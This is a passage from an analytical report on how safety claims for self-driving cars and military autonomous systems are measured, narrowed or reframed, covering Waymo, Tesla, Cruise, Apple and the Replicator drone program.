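If engineers find that all six freeway failures came from software that misreads lane closures at high speed, they have a reason beyond the failure count to expect fewer failures on streets. The mistake is only in the failure rate recalculated without freeways. Dropping freeways can still be the right decision even if the evidence against them is thin, because nobody has to prove that a road is dangerous before staying off it.

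### How many miles a claim needs

These bounds can require an enormous amount of testing, as Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained in 1993 in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Aviation authorities wanted the most critical flight software to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of running one copy.

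Littlewood and Strigini also examined how well a successful test predicts future reliability. Suppose an engineer starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another s hours without one is then t/(t + s). When s equals t, this is one half, so a year without failure justifies only even odds of a second. If the system spent only a fifth of that year in the conditions where a company still allows it to operate, the even odds apply to only about the next ten weeks of operation in those conditions.

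In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. To show with 95% confidence that the cars' fatality rate is no higher than American drivers' 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

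Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough test miles to support a safety claim before putting cars on sale. Waymo has since driven 271 million miles in commercial service with nobody at the wheel. That is close to their first figure of 275 million, but it doesn't settle how the fleet's death rate compares with the national rate. The 275 million applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. The national rate also covers rural roads and freeways, so it is the wrong comparison for a service on city streets. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

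Injuries are far more common than deaths, so evidence about them comes sooner. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered only 7.1 million miles, to October 2023. It found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on about three crashes, but its upper bound is still about 1.1 per million miles, well under the human rate.

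All these calculations assume that the test miles resemble the miles in service. In 2017, Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo worked out what engineers can claim when the two differ. In the worst case, all the remaining risk sits in the condition with the most use in service relative to its testing. Suppose a fleet completes nine million street miles and one million freeway miles without a failure, and then does half its driving in service on freeways. The freeway failure rate could be as high as 3 per million miles, so the overall rate in service could be as high as 1.5 per million, compared with 0.3 per million if driving in service matched the test mix.

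If the company drops freeways, its bound for the remaining service is 3 divided by nine million miles, or 0.33 per million miles. Narrowing the conditions strengthens the claim here because it removes the part that the company had barely tested. A company that retreats to conditions covering only a fifth of its test miles ends up with a weaker claim.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo's main claim is that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, about 183 instead of the expected 1,024. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, about three instead of the expected 58.

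The number of Waymo crashes is fairly reliable, since federal rules require the company to report every crash with an alleged injury. The estimate for human drivers involves more judgement. Waymo starts from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, on the types of road it uses, excluding freeways. It raises the injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

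Waymo introduced this last adjustment in October 2024. Its cars spend more time in busy districts where people crash more often, so the change raised the human crash rates by 18% to 29% and made Waymo look better. Waymo made the change openly, which matters because readers may be suspicious of a company that moves the benchmark in its own favour. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) dates and explains the change, gives the old and new rates side by side, and keeps the old comparison available for download. In the same update, Waymo began counting some of its own crashes that it had previously left out because their reports mentioned injuries of unknown severity. The company thanked two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, for prompting some of the changes.

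The cars do much better than human drivers even without the adjustments. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% would fall to about 74%. Without the weighting by district as well, using the 29% from 2024, it would fall to about 66%. Both adjustments are reasonable, so 66% is too low.

Critics also object to the comparison because robotaxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that this can artificially lower the injury rate, and according to Auto Service World, nearly half of the Waymo cars in one study's reportable crashes had no occupants. Waymo replies that its injury figures include pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board. Since crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes, empty cars probably explain little of the difference.

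The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. Waymo says it wants to measure the effect of its service on the roads as they are. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that used a tougher standard, human drivers of recent car models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers. Nobody has a good comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

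The study with the empty cars came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* says the study also found 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. The average over four cities hid the result in Austin, where the cars crashed about as often as people did, though on a small sample.

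*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types. This requires no mileage figures, so errors in estimates of human mileage can't affect the results, but the comparison can't show how often the cars crash. The results agree with Waymo's finding of especially large reductions in crashes at intersections and in crashes that involve no other vehicle.

A harder problem is that no single system drove all 271 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, made this point to Sataua (2026) for the Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo combines the miles from its different software versions and answers that recent miles dominate the total. They do make up a good part of it. *Credibility-Weighted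 Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives 170.7 million miles in four cities to the end of 2025. If these were the four cities Waymo had reported on before it added Atlanta, about 35% of the fleet's total miles in them came from the first half of 2026. The reduction in injury crashes was also 82% in the previous update, which Waymo (2026) published in June with data through March.

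For a new software release, Waymo relies on pre-release tests and a safety case. The crash record is evidence that releases that passed this process have done well so far. It is weaker evidence about the next release, and weaker still if that release is meant for a new kind of road.

### The withdrawal from freeways

By 2026, Waymo offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On May 18, some of its cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, made changes, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

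California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesperson who called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not require. The company kept running on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

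Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the November incidents and no car hit anything, so these incidents would never appear in a crash record. The DMV had reason not to wait for crashes, because a closed lane can have people on foot in it, a freeway car that enters one may be moving fast, and Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for crash statistics to reveal a problem soon.

The incidents also show a limit of using a map to define safe conditions. Route 101 was an approved road, but part of it can become a building site overnight. The boundary then protects the workers only if the car detects the change.

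The 82% figure still holds for city streets, and the ban hardly affects it. Waymo had excluded freeways from its human benchmark years before, so it did not drop them after seeing bad results. The independent IIHS study also excluded them, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years.

Waymo describes the comparison as covering surface streets but does not state plainly whether its 271.3 million miles include some on freeways. If they do, the true street rate could be somewhat higher than 0.67. For example, if a tenth of the miles were on freeways and every injury crash happened on a street, the street rate would be 0.67/0.9, or about 0.75 per million miles, and the reduction would be 80% instead of 82%.

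The withdrawal could change the street driving. A trip from San Francisco to San Jose that used to take the freeway now runs for many miles along ordinary roads, perhaps faster and less familiar ones than the cars usually drive. The effect is probably small, because the fleet already covers millions of street miles a week, and Waymo can check for it in later data. Streets have construction zones too. The street record includes any injuries the cars caused in those zones, but not the times a car drove into one and nobody was hurt.

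Waymo has no comparable safety claim for freeways. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare with human drivers and will publish a separate comparison when it has enough. So "82% fewer injury crashes" was never evidence about freeways, even when passengers were riding on them. The same is true of snow, which Waymo's current cities rarely get. A passenger who had read only the headline figure could easily have thought it covered both.

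Waymo changed its cars after May, but they entered another closure within about three months of the service's return, so the count of clean freeway miles should restart from zero after a second fix. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. This is a sensible precaution, but those miles will show how the car performs alone only if the company also reports when the specialists had to step in.

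Waymo pulled back from freeways publicly, left the old figures available, and says it wants to return. Reimer thinks robotaxis will need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand, and that companies would earn more trust by being open about their limits.

### Apple's car

Apple scaled back its plans for a self-driving car in stages. It began the project in about 2014 and said very little about it, so this account relies mainly on Bloomberg's reporting. Apple first wanted a car that could drive itself everywhere and had no steering wheel or pedals. In December 2022, Bloomberg reported that the car would now have both and would drive itself only on highways. In January 2024, it reported that Apple had reduced the plan further, to driver assistance that needs a person's constant attention, and would launch the car no earlier than 2028. Apple cancelled the project the following month.

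These changes did little harm to anyone outside the company, because Apple had made no public safety claims and nobody had bought a car. Apple chose highways, which its engineers apparently saw as the easiest place for a car to drive itself. That view is plausible because highways have no crossings and few pedestrians, but Waymo built its record on city streets and had to leave the freeways. A developer can't tell from general principles which roads will be easy for its system, and it may have the least evidence about the roads that look simplest.

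## Putting a human back in charge

When a self-driving car struggles in rain or on freeways, its maker can keep it off wet roads and freeways, or let it keep driving there with a person behind the wheel to supervise. Adding a supervisor changes the original promise, which was for a car that drives on its own. The change can look small because it needs no new software and the car still goes everywhere the maker promised. But the supervisor will sometimes be tired or looking at a phone, and the car and supervisor together have a different failure rate from the car alone.

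People come to harm when the software makes a dangerous error and the supervisor misses it. If e is the rate of dangerous errors and m is the chance that the supervisor misses one, the rate of harm h is:

h = e × m

Suppose the software makes one dangerous error in every 1,000 trips, and the driver misses one error in 100. Harm then occurs once in 100,000 trips. If the company removes the driver, nobody catches the errors, and harm occurs 100 times as often.

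Suppose the engineers make errors ten times rarer. If the driver stays as alert as before, harm falls to once in a million trips. But she now goes 10,000 trips between errors instead of 1,000. If her attention drifts and she misses one error in five, harm occurs once in 50,000 trips, twice as often as before the software improved.

| | Software errors | Errors the driver misses | Harm with a driver | Harm without one |
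|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 1 in 1,000 trips | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Better software, alert driver | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Better software, inattentive driver | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The break-even point here is a miss rate of one in ten. Above that rate, the better software makes the supervised car more dangerous, even though a test of the software alone would show a tenfold improvement.

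The formula is a simplification. Some missed errors do no damage, and a nervous supervisor can cause a crash by grabbing the wheel. It also matters which errors m refers to. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) multiplies general miss rates. If a person overlooks 20% of hazards and an AI system overlooks 30%, both overlook 6% of them, or 15% if the person is tired and overlooks half. Multiplying the rates works only if the two fail independently. Low sun can dazzle a driver and a camera at once, and then the true figure is higher.

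### Why supervisors stop watching

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, and then rely on a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person struggles to keep watching for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. The operator's skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may ironically require the greatest investment in operator training.

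Drivers behave much as Bainbridge would have expected. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, people using Volvo's Pilot Assist, a level 2 system, were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. Two later studies also followed drivers for a month. One gave Volvos to 29 volunteers, and the other gave Teslas with Autopilot, the company's basic driver-assistance system, to 14, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024). IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that one group of Volvo drivers was distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. The Tesla drivers covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They usually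 responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel, and many learned the timing of the reminders.

These studies are small, and none of them varied how often the software made mistakes. They show that attention falls as people get used to automation, which is slightly different from showing that it falls as automation improves. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites a 2013 experiment that comes closer to showing the latter, in which drivers watched the road less when several automated systems assisted them than when they had simpler ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. It also cites an economic analysis in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

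Tesla disputes that its drivers become complacent. Tesla's *Article 39* presents the company's evidence to European regulators on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its more advanced system. It reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America in late 2025 came within seven seconds of a warning to the driver. That is still about 13 million lane changes made just after the car had told the driver to pay attention. In a smaller European sample, supervisors checked a mirror, a side window or the screen before about 92% of lane changes, at least as often as people driving manually. But those supervisors were in Tesla's engineering vehicles, and a glance at a mirror doesn't prove that someone would notice an error. Tesla was also asking regulators to let the car start a manoeuvre even when it had detected that the driver was inattentive.

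Doctors who check a computer's suggestions have a related problem called automation bias, a tendency to accept the suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a real product that made three errors in ten, so these error rates may not apply in a hospital.

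Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial of doctors who could choose to consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases, and the researchers planted serious errors in the advice that one group received. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The newsletter writer Patel reports a diagnostic score of 84.9% for the group with sound advice and about 14 percentage points less for the group with the planted errors.

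Some clinicians resist incorrect AI advice better than others. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the field, found that researchers had not systematically tested whether clinicians lose the ability to step in as automation takes over, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with invented or selected cases.

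A supervisor who misses many of the software's errors can still do better with the software than without it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. On those figures, the feedback improves accuracy overall if the AI is right in more than about 26% of cases. But it is dangerous to use good results from the supervisor and software together as evidence that the software can work unsupervised.

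Software developers now face the same difficulty with AI agents that write code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

### Tesla's changing promise

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", at a safety level well above a human driver's. It sold the software as "Full Self-Driving Capability", for up to $15,000, and promised to deliver full autonomy through later updates. According to Electrek's *Tesla changes meaning of ‘Full Self-Driving’, gives up on promise of autonomy*, chief executive Elon Musk has predicted every year since 2018 that Tesla would succeed by the end of that year.

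The order page even contained part of a success criterion. Singh's *Tesla Updates FSD Package, Can Now Only Buy FSD Supervised* reproduces the old text, which made the features dependent on "reliability far in excess of human drivers" over billions of miles. This set a vague threshold and specified what evidence would count.

In March 2024 Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. Later that year it changed the order page to offer only the supervised product. The page now made the features depend on "development and regulatory approval" and no longer included the reliability threshold. New buyers could at least see that they would have to supervise the car. In August 2024 Tesla also deleted the 2016 announcement, which survives in the Internet Archive. The new name was public and accurate, but Tesla was removing the old criterion instead of keeping it available for comparison.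 In *Article 39*, Tesla writes that it has developed a feature "called Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" since 2020, four years before the feature had that name.

In September 2025 Tesla's board proposed a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion in stock, with ten million active FSD subscriptions among its milestones. The proposal defines FSD as an advanced driving system, whatever its marketing name, that provides "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions". Electrek interprets this as Tesla giving up its promise of autonomy. The order page had already dropped that promise a year earlier, but the new definition matters because the words "or similar" could allow a system that needs constant supervision to count towards the milestone. A shareholder who remembered the 2016 announcement might not realise this.

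Regulators and courts were meanwhile examining the marketing. California's Office of Administrative Hearings ruled that Tesla had advertised FSD falsely. In February 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced that Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its marketing there, which spared the company a 30-day suspension of its licences. A Florida jury had ordered Tesla to pay $243 million in 2025 over a fatal crash in 2019, after finding Autopilot partly responsible, and Gizmodo's *Tesla Owners Say Their Old FSD Contracts Were Quietly Changed* notes that a judge upheld the verdict in 2026. (Autopilot is a different product from FSD, but it also relies on an attentive driver.)

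Musk made the clearest admission on an earnings call in April 2026, when he said that Hardware 3, the computer in many of the older cars, "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD". He said that Tesla had once believed it would, but that the computer has an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth. The correction was frank and gave a technical reason, but it came nine and a half years after the original claim, and Tesla had no concrete plan for replacing the computers.

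Two months later, owners reported changes to their old purchase agreements. Oliver Abcarius had bought FSD for a 2018 Model 3 in August 2019, and looked for the agreement while preparing a refund case. Gizmodo reports that he found a document labelled "Full-Self Driving (Supervised)" with the 2019 date, and a link to an invalid page. Electrek's *Tesla retroactively added ‘supervised’ to FSD contracts owners signed years ago* confirmed that other owners had similar problems. Abcarius told Electrek that only the documents that would mention FSD failed to open.

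The reports show that Tesla's system had put the new name on an old agreement and that owners could not open the originals. Because nobody could read the documents, the reports don't show that anyone rewrote the terms. A database that updates product names automatically might explain the label but not the missing files, and Tesla did not immediately answer Gizmodo's questions. The missing files matter because a certified class action covers Tesla's statements from 2016 to 2024, and an arbitrator has already ordered the company to refund $10,600 to one buyer.

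Tesla has dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) in Europe. The Dutch regulator, RDW, approved a restricted version of FSD in April 2026 but stated that a car with it "is not self-driving". Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that in October Tesla began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, while keeping the old name in the United States. Carscoops' *Tesla Drops ‘Full Self-Driving’ Name For ‘Assisted Driving’ In Europe* adds that seven more EU countries had approved the system by then, and that a vote on EU-wide approval had slipped to December. Tesla's page for owners who want to transfer the software to a new car does connect the two names, calling it "Full Self-Driving (FSD) Capability, now Tesla Assisted Driving Basic", although the names imply very different capabilities.

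### What Tesla's crash figures compare

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page advertises seven times fewer major and minor collisions with FSD. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the figures behind a February 2026 update. It lists 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the US and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles. Electrek reports that Tesla compared this with one every 660,000 miles for the average American driver, an eightfold difference.

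The two figures count different things. Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint goes off. For the average driver, Tesla used a federal survey of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. A car can need a tow even if its airbags didn't go off, so the survey includes milder crashes and makes the average driver look worse. The average American car is also more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that come with every new Tesla. Tesla acknowledges that its estimate has limitations, including that the survey leaves out crashes not reported to the police, which makes the average driver look better.

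Researchers told Reuters about the first two problems, and its investigation prompted two senators to ask the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in June 2026 whether it had checked Tesla's claims. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) reports that Musk and other leaders had cited statistics to claim that FSD was up to ten times safer than human drivers. Stan's *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that the company also presented disputed figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands.

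A fairer comparison is with Teslas that people drive themselves, and Tesla calls this the "most direct and statistically valid" one. *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman's critique of the company's November 2025 report, makes the comparison for highways. Teslas with FSD went 8.9 million miles per major collision, against 1.5 million for the average American vehicle and 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. FSD's advantage is therefore about six times over the average vehicle, but 1.8 times over those manually driven Teslas.

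The best evidence for Tesla's position is in *Article 39*. It covers January to October 2025 in North America and separates four types of road. Tesla spent several months checking the data with the Dutch regulator.

| Type of road | Miles with FSD (millions) | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual driving | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 1,206 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% |
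| Arterial roads | 201 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% |
| Urban collector roads | 423 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% |
| Local streets | 82 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% |
| All four | 1,912 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 61% |

Adding up Tesla's figures gives the 61% reduction in the last row, which is too high because owners did 63% of their FSD driving on highways, where crashes are rarest, compared with 46% of their manual driving. On the same mix of roads as FSD, manually driven Teslas would have had about 753 major collisions, compared with 382 for Teslas using FSD. That is a 49% reduction, which is still large.

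Some of that 49% may come from when and where people use the software. Tesla states that the comparison does not control for traffic, weather or time of day, and that it shows association, not causation. A driver who sees a difficult junction ahead may switch the system off. If she crashes more than five seconds later, Tesla counts the crash against manual driving. This raises the manual crash rate and lowers the FSD rate, because drivers handle the difficult miles themselves. Koopman points out that NHTSA's reporting rule uses a 30-second window. The FSD group also includes only cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group appears to include older models.

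Koopman also objects that a violent crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. This is a serious problem for the comparison with the average driver, but a smaller one for the comparison between Teslas, because it should affect both groups. Tesla has reasonable evidence that owners who supervise FSD have serious crashes no more often than owners who drive themselves, and perhaps much less often. Koopman is less convinced and notes that IIHS regards such systems as convenience features, not safety features.

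Changes in the mix of roads can mislead Tesla's critics too. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues that FSD's record is getting worse, and notes that the share of its miles driven on non-highway roads rose from 36% in the November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026. If the crash rate on each type of road had stayed at its 2025 level, that shift would still have raised the overall rate by about 7%.

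### What supervised miles cannot show

A person was in charge for all of these miles. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) quotes Tesla as saying that "under your active supervision, your likelihood of being in a collision goes down", which describes the benefit correctly. In *Article 39*, the company credits the driver, the attention monitoring and the software together, and objects to judging FSD on its manoeuvres alone. But Musk has also tied driverless operation to a total of supervised miles. According to Electrek, he first indicated that 6 billion would be enough and later raised the figure to 10 billion. Those miles are useful for training the software and finding its mistakes, but their crash rate is weak evidence of how the car would do alone.

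This follows from the formula, because Tesla's data give h, about 0.20 major collisions per million miles, but e and m are both unknown. If we assume for simplicity that every collision came from a software error that the driver missed, the rate of software errors is h divided by m. The same 382 collisions could therefore come from cars with very different software error rates, depending on m.

| Share of dangerous errors that drivers catch | Major collisions per million miles without a driver | Compared with manually driven Teslas |
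|---|---|---|
| 99 in 100 | 20 | About 50 times as many |
| 9 in 10 | 2 | About 5 times as many |
| 1 in 2 | 0.4 | About the same |

On this assumption, FSD without a driver would match manually driven Teslas only if owners currently miss about half of FSD's dangerous errors. Tesla's evidence that its drivers are attentive therefore weakens the case for removing them. The real range is narrower than the one in the table, because other road users cause some of the collisions and no supervisor could have prevented those.

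Records of when drivers take over would help separate the two unknowns. An engineer could replay each takeover in a simulator to see whether the car would have crashed. A simple count of takeovers is harder to interpret. A falling rate of disengagements, which Tesla presents as a sign that the system is improving, could also mean that drivers have stopped paying attention.

Tesla's European engineering fleet comes somewhat closer to testing the software, because its operators have instructions to step in as little as possible. The fleet drove 793,000 miles without a collision that Tesla attributes to FSD. By the rule of three, that supports only the claim that such collisions happen fewer than 3.8 times per million miles, and this limit is many times higher than the rate for manual driving.

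FSD's safety record under supervision also depends on who is supervising. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a Tesla video from July 2026 about a 93-year-old owner who uses FSD to visit her family, and a post in which Musk wrote that the technology "enables safer mobility for senior citizens". Many older people drive well, and a car that steers itself might help them keep their independence. But someone who buys it because of slow reactions or poor eyesight will probably miss more of its errors than the average owner, so the average crash rate may not apply to them. Even an attentive supervisor can't catch an error with only half a second to respond. NHTSA has been investigating FSD since 2025 over reports that cars ran red lights, including six crashes, four of them with injuries, and is examining, among other things, whether the drivers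 had enough warning or time to respond.

### Driverless taxis and remote helpers

Tesla is collecting the evidence it needs for a driverless claim. It launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. By February 2026 the fleet had reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. Osmonbekov reports that this was about eight times the average American rate, while Electrek puts it at about four times the rate for human drivers in similar urban conditions. Both comparisons may be somewhat unfair to Tesla, because robotaxi companies must report minor collisions that most drivers would never report to the police. But a monitor was on board for most of those miles, so the record doesn't strongly support removing the monitor.

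*Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by August 2026. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by September 3. This is real progress towards the 2016 goal, though on chosen streets and in Tesla's own taxis rather than in customers' cars. A million miles is still a small sample. Even if the cars had injured nobody, the upper bound on their rate would be three injury crashes per million miles, barely below the 3.25 that Waymo estimates for human drivers in Austin.

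Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to help cars that have no one in the driver's seat. Motorhead counts five interventions by Tesla's remote operators in recent federal crash reports and questions whether the service is level 4. The level depends on what the remote staff do. If they occasionally advise a stopped car, the car may still be driving itself, but if safety depends on someone watching a video feed and braking in time, that person is supervising the car remotely.

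Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, relied heavily on remote advisers. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise's staff had to assist the cars every two and a half to five miles. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, replied that the cars received help 2% to 4% of the time, in difficult urban settings. Such advisers mostly answer questions, such as how to get past a parked lorry. They catch errors only when the car detects that it needs help, so m is close to 1 when the car is confident and wrong.

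In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too and stopped. The car's software misread the collision as a side impact and pulled over to clear the lane, dragging the woman, who was under the car, about 20 feet. The software did not request human approval before moving the car, and a remote adviser would have had only seconds to object.

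California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. In November 2024, it admitted submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition. GM was open about the change of goal and said it would combine Cruise's engineers with its own to work on driver assistance instead.

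GM already sold Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads but requires them to watch the road. Koopman cites the company's claim of 700 million hands-free miles without a crash in which the system was at fault. That record reflects the software and drivers together, so it has the same limits as Tesla's. The record will matter again if GM follows its October 2025 plan to sell a car in 2028 that lets the driver look away from the road.

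## Counting something else as delivery in military programs

Armed forces can rarely test a weapon in the war they bought it for, so in peacetime a program has to report other measures, such as how many weapons it has ordered or delivered, or how well one performed in a demonstration. Managers need these figures, but each measures only part of the progress from a signed contract to a weapon that works in combat.

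Suppose an army orders 5,000 attack drones, and after two years its suppliers have delivered 1,000. At any time 80% of those are fit to fly. Jamming and bad weather stop half of them on the way, and 60% of the rest hit the right target. The number of hits is

1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 240.

The army could truthfully announce 5,000, 1,000 or 240. If jamming stopped nine drones in ten instead of half, the 240 hits would fall to 48, but the other two figures wouldn't change. So a delivery count can't support a claim about performance. It can't support a safety claim either, because it doesn't include how often a drone hits the wrong target.

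### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, an initiative to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, such as drones and uncrewed boats, within 18 to 24 months. The systems would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to accept losing many of them, and would help offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion over two years. Officials set a quantity and a deadline but published no standard for how well the systems had to work. They also classified the exact quantity, and some executives whose companies held Replicator contracts told The Washington Times (2025) that they didn't know it.

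The deadline fell in August 2025. That month, T.S. Allen spoke at a Brookings Institution event. He had run the first part of Replicator at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* quotes him as saying that the team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" by the time he left earlier that summer. He said thousands more were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line".

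Much of the later reporting leads back to Allen. Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites one former official for the statement that the Pentagon had fielded "only hundreds" by summer 2025, and links to the Brookings event. The Washington Times interviewed a dozen people and reached the same conclusion, but it also cited the Congressional Research Service. DefenseScoop, however, heard similar accounts from several current and former officials. The figure is credible because Allen was in charge of the work and had no obvious reason to understate it. But he left in June, so he could not have counted deliveries in the last two months.

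Officials who defended the program mostly described something other than the number of systems in use.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Hicks | "On track to meet our stated goal" | A forecast |
| June 2025 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | "Enormous strides toward" fielding multiple thousands | Progress, without a number |
| August 2025 | Allen | Hundreds delivered, thousands on contract | Deliveries and orders |
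| August 2025 | A defense official | Steps to ensure a "successful transition" of "proven" capabilities | A transfer between offices |
| December 2025 | Admiral Samuel Paparo, Indo-Pacific commander | "Very much alive" | The program's survival |

As far as outsiders can tell, none of these statements is false, and Allen distinguished deliveries from orders. But a reader who saw only "successful transition" might think the thousands had been delivered.

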